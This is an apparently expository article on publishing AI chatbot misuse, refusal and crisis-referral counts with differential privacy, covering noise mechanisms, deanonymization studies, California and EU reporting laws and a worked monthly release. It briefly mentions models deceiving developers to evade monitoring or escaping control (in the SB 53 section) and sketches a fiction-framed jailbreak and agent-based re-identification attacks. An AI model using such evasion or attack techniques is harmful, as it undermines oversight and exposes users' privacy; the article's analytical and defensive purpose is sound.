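# Publishing AI misuse and usage statistics with differential privacy

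## Misuse counts, privacy leaks and the trusted curator

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a published statistic's value would have been almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Publishers usually achieve this by adding a small amount of random noise to the statistic before releasing it. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in a 2006 conference paper and published an updated version of the paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, in 2017. The US Census Bureau and several large technology companies have since used differential privacy.

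Differential privacy looks well suited to the conversation logs held by companies that run AI chatbots. These logs show how often people try to misuse models such as ChatGPT or Claude and how often the safeguards work, and regulators and outside researchers want those figures. But the logs also contain details of users' illnesses, debts and quarrels, and few users would want a stranger to learn even that a safety system had flagged them.

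### From chat logs to counts

An abuse count is the number of messages, conversations or users that broke a developer's usage rules in a given period, for example by asking for working malware. A refusal count is the number of times the model declined a request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a jailbreak count may include attempts, successes or both. One conversation can add to all three counts if a user asks for malware, the model declines, and the user then asks for a story in which a programmer recites the code.

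There are too many conversations for people to read, often millions, so a classifier labels them. The classifier is a model, often a language model, that reads each message or conversation and returns a label such as "jailbreak attempt" or "none". The count is the number of positive labels.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a pipeline of this kind to count personal disclosures in donated ChatGPT histories. The pipeline gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, a short prompt with a few rules and four examples. The model flagged 428,865 of 1,242,109 messages (34.5%). To check its output, one author compared 100 randomly chosen results with hand-assigned labels.

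Their prompt asked only for statements about age, gender or family role, and religion or background. But job and education was the largest topic when the same model sorted the flagged messages, at 25.1%, while age made up 1.5% and gender 0.3%. The count therefore covers much more than the prompt's wording suggests, and the same could easily happen with a label such as "abuse".

False positives can also inflate counts of rare events. Suppose that a million conversations include 1,000 real jailbreak attempts, and that a classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent conversations. It would count 900 real attempts and 9,990 innocent conversations, for a total of 10,890. Differential privacy protects whatever count the classifier produces, but does not correct these errors.

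### Why removing names is not enough

A developer could instead delete names from the logs and let researchers do their own counting. Zaman and Garimella tested how much such logs still reveal about users. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid, consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age, gender and country. They then removed messages that their filter flagged as self-descriptions, and all users with ten or fewer messages, which left 1,057 people. They had the same Llama model guess each person's country, gender and age bracket from the remaining messages, starting with the earliest 5% of the history and then using longer and longer portions.

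The table gives the results for the full histories as F1 scores, weighted by group size. F1 combines precision (the share of guesses for a group that are right) and recall (the share of the group's members that the model finds) into a number between 0 and 1.

| Attribute | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
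| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

For users whose country or gender the model identified correctly, the first 5% of the history was enough in the median case. The age result is much weaker, barely better than the simpler model's.

The country score needs careful reading because Brazilians mostly revealed their country by writing in Portuguese, and some place names may have stayed in the text. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities, but their methods section describes using entity recognition only for the disclosure audit and only on English text. The model also mistook about half of the women for men and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket, so a scrubbed log can expose one user and produce a false profile of another.

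Some details can identify a person, though country and gender do not. Latanya Sweeney showed decades ago that ZIP code, gender and date of birth single out about 87% of the US population, and AI agents with web search have now made this kind of matching easy for ordinary text. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes an attack on interviews that Anthropic had released publicly, in which an agent matched scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. According to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), the attack re-identified 6 of the 24 interviewees who had mentioned specific research projects.

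Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages, so that they knew the correct identities. They masked the named entities in a sample of the transcripts that agents could re-identify, and at least one agent still found the person in 85.3% of the sample. That figure does not apply to ordinary chat users, many of whom have no public page to find. Among Anthropic's 1,250 real interviews, Wen and Li verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Even at that rate, a developer with millions of users could hardly publish its logs.

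### How exact counts leak

Publishing only totals keeps the text of conversations private, but exact totals can still reveal information about individuals. Suppose a firm's 40 employees use a chatbot through a company account, and the provider shows their manager how many of them have at least one flagged conversation on file. On Friday the number is 3. Maria leaves the firm, the provider deletes her data over the weekend, and nobody else's record changes. On Monday the number is 2, so the manager knows that Maria was one of the three. If the number had stayed at 3, the manager would know that she was not.

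This is a differencing attack. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives a similar case, in which an employer sees how many staff are receiving cancer treatment and notices that the number rose on the day someone joined. Hiding small numbers does not help, since a fall from 412 to 411 is just as revealing as a fall from 3 to 2. The attacker must know that only one person's data changed. That is rarely possible with a large chatbot's worldwide total, but it becomes much easier once a developer breaks its figures down by customer, country, language and day.

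### The definition

Differential privacy blocks this attack by making the published number random in a controlled way. Call two data sets D and D′ neighbours if they are identical except that one of them contains one additional person's data. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a data set and produces a result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible results,

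Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Either of the two neighbouring datasets can be D, so the bound holds in both directions. Adding or removing one person can therefore change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

The bound also limits what the manager can learn about Maria. Suppose the manager knows everyone else's record and thinks there is a 50% chance that Maria was flagged. After seeing one count with ε = 1, the manager can be at most 73% sure that she was. If the manager's initial estimate were 1%, it could rise to at most 2.7%.

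Differential privacy limits only what others can learn about a person because that person's data was included. Dwork and colleagues use the example of a study that links smoking to lung disease. A reader who knows that Alice smokes will conclude that she is at high risk, whether or not she took part in the study. Similarly, a count showing that most accounts at a firm attempt jailbreaks would make readers suspect every employee there, including any whose conversations were not in the data.

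How small ε should be is still an open question. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases. It adds that many real deployments have used values between 1 and 20, and that experiments at the upper end of this range have not always found meaningful privacy. A final version replaced the draft in March 2025.

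A common variant allows a small exception. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Roughly, the ε bound may fail with probability δ. Steinke suggests values such as ε ≈ 1 and δ ≤ 10⁻⁶. Such a tiny δ is needed because the definition permits even a procedure that publishes each user's complete record with probability δ. With 10 million users and δ = 10⁻⁵, that procedure would expose the records of about 100 people. A sensible δ is therefore far smaller than one divided by the number of users.

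### Adding noise to one count

For a count, the standard tool is the Laplace mechanism. Its noise depends on the sensitivity of the statistic, the most that one person's data can change it. If f is the statistic and Δ its sensitivity, the mechanism publishes

f(D) + Y, where Y comes from a Laplace distribution with scale b = Δ/ε.

The Laplace distribution peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. With scale b, its density at y is (1/(2b)) × e^(−|y|/b), and its standard deviation is √2 × b.

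Suppose a developer wants to publish how many users attempted a jailbreak in March, and the true number is 412. Each user counts once however many times they tried, so the sensitivity is 1, and at ε = 1 the noise scale is also 1. The program adds a random noise value, say 1.3, and the developer publishes the rounded result, 413. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 and falls within 3 of zero about 95% of the time.

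Suppose the true count is 412 with Maria's data and 411 without it. A result of exactly 413 before rounding has a density of ½e⁻¹ ≈ 0.18 in the first case and ½e⁻² ≈ 0.07 in the second. The ratio is e, the highest that the privacy guarantee allows when ε = 1. No other result gives a higher ratio, because changing the true count by one changes its distance from any given point by at most one.

The noise is the same size for a count of 412 as for a count of 400,000, so large totals lose almost no accuracy. For the manager of the 40-person firm, an error of up to 3 on a true count of 3 makes the number nearly useless, which is also why it no longer exposes Maria. At ε = 0.1, the noise scale rises to 10 and the 95% range widens to about 30 in either direction.

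### Repeated releases and later processing

If a developer publishes the same count 100 times, each time with fresh noise at ε = 1, anyone can average the results. The standard deviation of the average is only about 0.14, so rounding will almost always recover the exact number. Differential privacy accounts for this with a composition rule, under which the ε values of separate releases add up. They add because the probabilities of independent noise multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁+ε₂). The 100 counts together have ε = 100, which gives no real protection.

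The privacy budget is the total ε that a developer allows across all releases drawing on the same people's data. Near and Darais give the example of ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each, which use up a budget of 1. With a fixed budget, publishing more numbers requires more noise on each one. If the privacy losses are simply added, releasing k counts within a total of ε requires a noise scale of k/ε on each. Steinke shows that no better bound exists for pure ε-differential privacy, but that the full loss in his worst case occurs only if all k noise values are positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. Accepting a small δ lets a developer disregard such rare events and prove a lower total loss, which helps when publishing many numbers.

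Composition also applies across organisations that do not communicate. Dwork and colleagues describe two hospitals with overlapping patients that each publish with a guarantee of ε, so a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε.

Post-processing a noisy number, such as by rounding it, turning it into a percentage or plotting it, does not weaken the privacy guarantee as long as nobody goes back to the raw data. It can still reduce accuracy. For instance, replacing negative counts with zero pushes small counts upwards on average. The guarantee also does not cover other figures. If the developer publishes an exact count from the same logs elsewhere, that count leaks as much information as it would have if the noisy number had never been published.

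### Messages, conversations and users

So far each person has been counted once, but chat logs contain many messages per person. The developer has to decide whether the guarantee covers a single message, a whole conversation or everything from one user. Near and Darais consider this choice in many ways more important than the value of ε.

They illustrate it with a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the privacy unit is one sale, noise of one or two lattes satisfies the definition, but anyone who knows the other customers' purchases can still tell that this customer bought hundreds. Message-level privacy leaves a user who sends 300 jailbreak prompts in a month similarly exposed. If each prompt is protected at ε = 1, the bound for all 300 together is ε = 300.

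Protecting the whole user requires a contribution cap, a limit on how much one user can add to the count, which becomes the sensitivity. The noise for a count of flagged messages at ε = 1 would be as follows, with caps chosen for illustration.

| Privacy unit | Neighbouring data sets differ in | Cap on flagged messages | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | one message | none needed | 1 |
| Conversation | one conversation | 20 per conversation | 20 |
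| User | everything from one user | 50 per user | 50 |

With the user cap, the person with 300 prompts adds only 50 to the total. A low cap makes the count miss much of what the heaviest abusers do, while a high cap requires enough noise to obscure it. A cap that resets every month gives weaker protection, because it protects what someone did in March but not a habit that shows up every month. Counting users instead of messages avoids most of these problems, but it measures how many people misuse the system rather than how much they misuse it.

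Conversation-level privacy lies in between. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a Google Research method for summarising chatbot use, treats each conversation as the protected record. A person with fifty conversations on one theme therefore has less protection than the stated ε might suggest. Readers can judge this only if the publisher reports the protected unit along with ε and δ, and *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) finds that real deployments often do not fully disclose their guarantees.

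### The trusted curator

Everything above assumes a trusted curator, a party that holds the raw data, computes the statistic and adds the noise. For chat logs this is the AI developer, which stores the conversations and runs a classifier on them. The adversary is anyone who sees the published figures. The guarantee defined by Dwork and colleagues holds even if this adversary has unlimited computing power and any amount of outside knowledge, up to the records of everyone except the person under attack.

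The trusted-curator model assumes that the curator will not look at the sensitive data directly, will not share it and cannot be hacked, according to NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*. A chatbot company may not meet the first assumption in its normal work, because staff who investigate abuse may have to open flagged conversations. If the raw logs leak, the noise in the published counts does not protect the users whose conversations are exposed. The model also assumes that the curator counts correctly and draws the noise honestly, which is an awkward assumption when a company is reporting on its own safety record.

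The alternative is local differential privacy, in which each user's device adds noise before sending anything to the company. The oldest method, randomised response, comes from surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour. Each device holds a yes or no, here whether its user attempted a jailbreak. It reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), about 73% at ε = 1, and the opposite answer otherwise. The company knows these odds and can correct the total for them. It doesn't need to collect the true answers, but the errors from all the devices add up. With a million users and ε = 1, the estimated total has a standard deviation of about 960, against 1.4 for a trusted curator, so the 412 users who attempted a jailbreak would be too few to distinguish from the noise. Google's RAPPOR and a data collection system at Apple have used local noise, and NIST notes that Apple's emoji statistics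 are useful only for the most popular emojis. When a chatbot runs on the company's servers, the company has to receive the conversation in order to answer it, so noise added on the device could hide the yes or no but not the text behind it.

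## The safety counts that laws and companies already produce

Chatbot companies already hold their users' conversations, so lawmakers can require them to count what those conversations contain. California and the European Union have begun to require this. Their laws produce counts of crisis referrals, serious incidents and moderation decisions, but not of jailbreaks or refusals, and none of the laws provides for adding noise to the counts.

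### Crisis referrals under SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that run companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline. From 1 July 2027, each company must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year, and describe its protocols for handling suicidal conversations. The office must post data from these reports on its website. A report filed in 2027 covers 2026, so companies should already be counting. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises them to keep logs that let them count referrals accurately.

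The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini with products marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.ai. But the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker markets it, so ChatGPT may well meet it.

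The number is hard to interpret because it counts referrals rather than users, so one user in a long crisis can add dozens, and a company that shows the hotline number at the slightest hint of distress will report more than one that waits for an explicit statement. An earlier version of the bill, described in another California Legislature analysis, would have required regular independent audits and counts of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The last count would have come closest to measuring a failure of the product, whereas referrals measure how often a safeguard is used. The final law requires neither the audits nor those counts.

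A noisy figure might not comply with the law, which requires "the number of times" a company issued a referral. That most naturally means an exact count. The law also limits the report to the listed items, which don't include a margin of error or a value of ε, so a company that added noise would have to explain it somewhere else. A contribution cap would be even harder to defend, because it would leave out referrals that the law requires the company to count.

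The law also bars identifiers and personal information about users from the report. An exact yearly total from a service with millions of users meets that condition for practical purposes. But if a companion app with 30 users reports zero referrals, anyone who knows one of those users learns that this person received none. The state office could keep the exact number and post a noisy one, but the law only requires it to post data from the reports, and it is unclear whether an altered figure would qualify.

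California added a second companion-chatbot law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that it limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and had OpenAI's support. The signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) leaves the yearly referral count unchanged. It introduces independent audits, but these only check compliance with the new child-safety chapter. The referral count is in a different chapter, so no outside auditor has to check it.

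The audit reports will also not be public. The state's Attorney General can obtain one for cause but must keep it confidential. According to CalMatters's bill history (2026), earlier drafts would have required the Attorney General to publish a yearly report on the audits from 2028, but legislators dropped that provision.

### Critical incidents under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) deals with much rarer events. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

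- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

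A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a model assisting with weapons, committing crimes autonomously or escaping control. Ordinary jailbreaks fall far below this threshold, so a developer could see millions of them without having to report any.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving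 out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

Noise would make such a report unreliable, because the yearly number will probably be very small. If the office added Laplace noise with a scale of 1 and rounded the result, a year without incidents would have a 30% chance of appearing to have at least one, and a year with a single incident would have a 30% chance of appearing to have none.

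The law also doesn't specify whose identity the office should hide. Leaving out names and details may be enough to protect victims or the employees who raised the alarm. Protecting developers with differential privacy would require treating each company as the privacy unit. The published result would then be almost as likely whether or not a given company had an incident, which would defeat much of the purpose of reporting.

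### The European duties

Two EU laws can apply to chatbot companies. The Digital Services Act regulates online intermediaries, including social platforms and search engines. It covers a chatbot only to the extent that the chatbot acts as an intermediary, for instance by searching the web. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them.

| Duty | What companies provide | Who receives it | What becomes public |
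|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, transparency reports | Numbers of official orders, user notices, moderation decisions and complaints, plus error rates of automated moderation | Everyone | The report itself |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Data for checking compliance or studying systemic risks, from services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Regulators and vetted researchers | The researchers' results |
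| AI Act, Article 73 | Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | No general duty to publish the reports |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Reports of serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No general duty to publish the reports |

The transparency reports come closest to the statistics that differential privacy handles well, since they contain large totals. But the Digital Services Act requires companies to report numbers of decisions and has no provision for approximate ones. It also defines content moderation as action against material that users supply, so a model's refusal to answer does not fit neatly into any of the categories. The Act does require companies to report the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools. That requirement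 would be worth copying in California's SB 243, whose referral counts will be published without such figures.

Article 40 leaves more room for noise. For each request, a regulator decides how vetted researchers may use a platform's data. A noisy table could be enough for a study of broad patterns, but not for a regulator checking whether a platform broke the law.

The AI Act's incident reports, like California's, concern single events. A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Randomising these reports would make them useless to an authority that needs to know who died and which system was involved. Under Article 73, a provider generally has 15 days to report, but 10 if someone has died and 2 if critical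 infrastructure is affected. The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

### What companies publish unprompted

The best-known voluntary figures come from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's work with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT behaves towards people in distress. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

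ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. Because OpenAI rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, the estimate could be anywhere between 1.16 and 1.24 million. Laplace noise at ε = 1, with each user counted once, would usually have changed the total by no more than 3. OpenAI could therefore have given each user a formal privacy guarantee for that week's figure without changing the published percentage, except in the unlikely case that the total was at a rounding boundary.

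OpenAI did not guarantee differential privacy, and rounding does not provide it. If the count is at a rounding boundary, one additional user is certain to change the published figure from 0.15% to 0.16%. Under differential privacy, one user could change the probability of either result only slightly. In practice, hardly anyone could exploit this in a worldwide percentage.

False positives matter far more here than noise, as they do for any rare event. If the classifier caught 90% of the real cases but wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, the measured share would be 0.15% when the true share was 0.10%.

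Developers publish enforcement counts too. Anthropic releases totals of banned accounts and appeals, and both Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many reports they send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Neither company gives a formal privacy guarantee for these totals, although OpenAI does add noise to its separate usage statistics, called OpenAI Signals.

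Adding noise to the child-safety counts would be of limited use, because NCMEC publishes exact yearly totals for each company. For counts of banned accounts, a developer could promise differential privacy for each account but not for each person. One spammer may open thousands of accounts under different names, and the developer often can't tell that they belong together.

### Would a noisy table count as anonymous in the EU?

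EU data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer that can show a table is anonymous can publish it much more freely. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted draft tests for anonymity on 7 July 2026, and the public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Anthropic already uses the tests to assess the research data it releases, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

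The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria for anonymity. Data that meet all three can safely be considered anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis.

**No record isolation** means that the data must not contain a combination of attributes that is unique to one person. An exact table showing one Portuguese-speaking user in Luxembourg who asked about weapons would fail this requirement. If the developer adds noise to every cell, a published 1 may stand for a true count of 0 or 2, so readers can't tell whether such a person exists. The developer must include empty cells when adding noise, because if the table showed only cells with real users, a cell's presence would reveal that somebody was in it.

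**No linkage** means that nobody should be able to match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. The EDPB warns that noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways, and that it is hard to tell whether inaccuracies are large enough to prevent a match. This is a fair objection to adding an arbitrary amount of noise to individual records. Differential privacy largely answers it, because the amount of noise is calculated and the resulting bound on privacy loss holds whatever other data an attacker has.

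**No inference** means that the data must not allow a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual. The EDPB gives the example of a company that reports paying its six engineers €550,000 in total. Another report shows that the five engineers in one team earn €480,000 in total, so the sixth must earn €70,000. The same subtraction exposed Maria when her employer's count fell from 3 to 2.

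To decide whether an inference depends on a person's data, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions of the published data, one produced with that person's records and one without. If the inference works only with the first version, the published data relate to that person. Differential privacy calls the data sets behind these two versions neighbouring data sets, and the EDPB's reasoning is very close to the definition of differential privacy. A conclusion that follows equally well from other people's data does not count against the publisher, as in Dwork and colleagues' smoking example.

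The test sets no numerical threshold. According to a footnote, it depends on whether the inference "works in the same way" in both versions. Only ε = 0 would make them exactly alike, and the published figure would then contain no information. But the EDPB also writes that the likelihood of identifying someone has to be insignificant, not zero, so a small ε should be acceptable. How small depends on who might read the table. The EDPB understands identification as distinguishing a person in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. Maria's manager, whose suspicion could rise from 50% to 73% at ε = 1, might well treat her differently. At ε = 0.1, the suspicion would rise to 52.5%. With a worldwide total, no reader is likely to know everyone else's record, and the guidelines cover only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use.

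Statistics about small groups could reveal what their members think, even at a low ε. In another of the EDPB's examples, a line manager sees that every member of a team gave the company culture a low score, and so learns each member's opinion. With noise added, the manager could no longer be certain, but in a large enough team the pattern of low scores would still be visible. Differential privacy permits this because removing one person's answer would barely change the result. The EDPB makes an exception for conclusions about "the population at large", but a single company's workforce may be too narrow to qualify.

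Under the draft, the same data can also be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, as Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* explains. This helps a developer that shares a table with one research institute under strict controls. It helps much less with a public table, which Maria's manager can read too.

A table with a small ε, noise in every cell and a guarantee covering all of each user's data would probably count as anonymous under the GDPR, but the label "differentially private" would be little evidence of anonymity at ε = 10. Even if the table is anonymous, the developer's logs are still personal data, and the developer needs a legal basis for turning them into statistics. Signs of suicidal planning are likely to count as health data, which also require one of the GDPR's special exemptions. These rules may change, because EU legislators have been discussing amendments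 to the GDPR that touch on the concept of personal data (SKW Schwarz, 2026).

### Trends, comparisons and single incidents

People who ask for safety statistics may want to follow a trend, compare companies or find out what happened in one case.

Noise barely affects a trend when the counts are large. Suppose a companion chatbot's referrals rise from 200,000 to 220,000 in a year. With a cap of 50 referrals per user and ε = 1 for each year, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 100, which is negligible against a rise of 20,000. For a small app that goes from 60 referrals to 90, the same noise would hide the change. Each year added to the series also uses up more of the privacy budget.

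A trend is much more sensitive to changes in measurement than to the noise. If the company adjusts its detector in June so that the hotline number appears sooner, referrals will rise even if the number of users in distress does not. Publishing the date of each such change, and running the old and new detectors side by side for a while, would improve the series more than removing the noise would.

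Readers can also compare companies despite some noise, but only if the companies use common definitions. Suppose one service has 10 million users and 20,000 referrals, and another has 100,000 users and 1,000 referrals. The rates are 2 and 10 per thousand users. Noise with the same cap and ε would change the smaller service's rate by about 0.7 per thousand, much less than the gap of 8. But readers couldn't tell whether the second service has more vulnerable users or just a more sensitive detector. They also couldn't calculate the rates from SB 243 reports alone, because the number of users is not among the items a company may include.

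Differential privacy makes companies' figures even harder to compare if each company sets its own cap on how many referrals it counts per user. A company with a cap of one will report a lower total than a competitor with a cap of 50, even if their users behave identically. To make the noisy figures comparable, a regulator would have to set the same privacy unit, cap and ε for every company.

Establishing what happened in a single incident requires exact details, which a total does not provide even without noise. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. A yearly count could show at most that the number of referrals was slightly higher or lower. His parents, or a court, would need to know what he wrote, what the chatbot answered and whether a safeguard should have been triggered. From July 2027, the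 law will require companies to preserve conversations that indicate serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years. This requirement applies once a company has alerted a child's parent to an imminent threat, or knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Those records have to be exact, so the company has to protect them with access controls and security instead of noise.

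## A worked monthly release of jailbreak, refusal and abuse counts

Monthly totals can remain useful after noise is added, unlike the records of a single incident. Suppose a chatbot service has 50 million accounts and handles 500 million conversations a month. Its developer wants to publish how often users try to jailbreak the model, how often they break the rules in other ways, and how often the model refuses a request. One common type of jailbreak occurs 20,000 times in the month and a rare type occurs 40 times, each time from a different account. The privacy unit is everything one account does in a month, and ε is 1.

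The service is invented, but the steps resemble those of a real release. In 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation began publishing daily counts of Wikipedia page views by country under differential privacy. *Publishing Wikipedia usage data with strong privacy guarantees* (Adeleye, Berghel and colleagues, 2023) describes how.

### Fixing the categories and labelling the conversations

The developer lists the categories before looking at the month's data, so the presence of a row reveals nothing about that data. The four rows here are the common jailbreak, the rare jailbreak, other abuse, and refusals. Wikimedia builds its much longer list from public information by combining every page with more than 150 views worldwide with a fixed set of countries. A fixed list cannot include kinds of abuse that nobody has thought of, so finding those requires other methods, such as the private clustering of Liu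 and colleagues.

Each category also needs a written definition. Here a jailbreak case is a conversation with at least one attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

A classifier then labels all 500 million conversations, though the developer could save money by labelling a random sample. The classifier has to label each conversation independently of the others. If the developer retrained it on the same month's logs, one user's messages could change the labels on other people's conversations, and the noise would no longer be enough to hide that user.

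Some categories are much harder to label than others. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used an OpenAI model to label conversations from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs published with the users' consent. They also labelled 300 of the conversations by hand. The model found 94% of the requests for fiction but only 69% of the sexually explicit ones.

### Capping and adding noise

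Next, the developer groups the flagged conversations by account and applies the contribution cap. If an account may add up to k cases in each of c categories, removing it changes the counts by at most kc in total. The Laplace noise on each count therefore needs the scale

b = kc/ε.

About 95% of Laplace noise falls within 3b of zero (more exactly, b × ln 20). At ε = 1 this gives the following errors.

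| Cap per category (k) | Categories (c) | Noise scale | 95% error | Share of the 20,000 | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ±3 | 0.015% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | ±12 | 0.06% | 30% |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | ±60 | 0.3% | 150% |
| 20 | 4 | 80 | ±240 | 1.2% | 600% |

The published count for the common type is accurate in every row. With a cap of 20, the count for the rare type could easily be anything from −20 to 100. The higher cap does not help with the rare type, because no account has more than one such case.

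The formula gives every count the same noise, but the developer can divide the privacy budget unequally. Earlier published figures show which counts are small, so the developer could assign 0.8 of its budget to the rare jailbreak, 0.1 to other abuse, and 0.05 each to the common jailbreak and refusals. With a cap of 1, the error is then about ±4 for the rare jailbreak and ±60 for the common one, which is only 0.3% of the common jailbreak's count.

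### Removing small cells

Many statistical offices hide small counts. If the developer does this too, it has to compare the noisy count with the threshold, because a threshold on the exact count can leak information. *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals* (Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such a threshold. Bots view an obscure Wikipedia page from every country, just often enough that one more view would get the page published. The attacker then emails a link to the target. If the target opens it, the page appears in the data for one country, which is probably where the target lives. An attacker could use fake chatbot accounts to fill the cells of a jailbreak table in the same way.

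Once the counts are noisy, the threshold is no longer needed for privacy, but it still removes misleading entries. Suppose the developer publishes 30 jailbreak types for 200 countries, with each account counted in only one of the 6,000 cells. Most cells are empty. With a noise scale of 1 and rounding, about 30% of the empty cells would show at least one case. If the developer removes every noisy count below 10, each empty cell has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of staying in the table, so a false entry would appear roughly once every seven months. With a cap of 20, the threshold would have to be 200 to give the same protection.

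The threshold also removes real cases. If the 40 rare jailbreaks come from 20 countries, the average cell holds two, and nearly all of these cells disappear. Readers who add up the published cells would conclude that the rare type hardly ever occurs. The developer should therefore also publish a worldwide total, which needs its own share of ε.

Wikimedia's data show how much the cap matters. Since February 2023, each user's device has marked the first ten different pages viewed on it each day, and only these enter the noisy counts. Wikimedia had stored its older logs as hourly totals, so it could no longer tell which views came from the same person. For those years it protected a fixed number of daily views instead. That number was especially high for data from before February 2017, because every edit preview could then count as a view.

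| Period | What the guarantee protects each day | Threshold | False entries among published counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 to February 2017 | 300 page views | 3,500 | below 20% |
| February 2017 to February 2023 | 30 page views | 450 | below 0.1% |
| Since February 2023 | one device, up to 10 pages | 90 | below 0.01% |

In the oldest data, the threshold removed up to 40% of the 1,000 largest daily counts.

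The newest data also benefit from Wikimedia's use of Gaussian noise, which follows the normal distribution and requires a small δ. If an account counts at most once in each of c categories, Gaussian noise has to grow only with the square root of c. Its extreme values are also rarer. At Wikimedia's settings, less than one in two million empty cells would exceed the threshold of 90. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and ten pages per device, about one in 16,000 would.

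### Publishing with error bars

The developer knows the exact distribution of the noise and can publish it without weakening the privacy guarantee. For example, a row might read "20,002, with a 95% margin of ±3 for privacy noise".

Triedman and colleagues observed 15 people with data science experience as they worked with noisy Wikipedia counts. The participants used a single margin of error easily but struggled when a task combined several noisy numbers, such as an average over ten days. Comparing two months of jailbreak counts poses the same difficulty. If each month has a margin of ±3, the margin for the change is about ±4 rather than ±6, because the two errors partly cancel on average. The developer can spare readers this calculation by publishing margins for the monthly change and the most useful sums.

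The label should also make clear that the margin covers only privacy noise. Caps and classifier mistakes can cause much larger errors.

### What the cap hides

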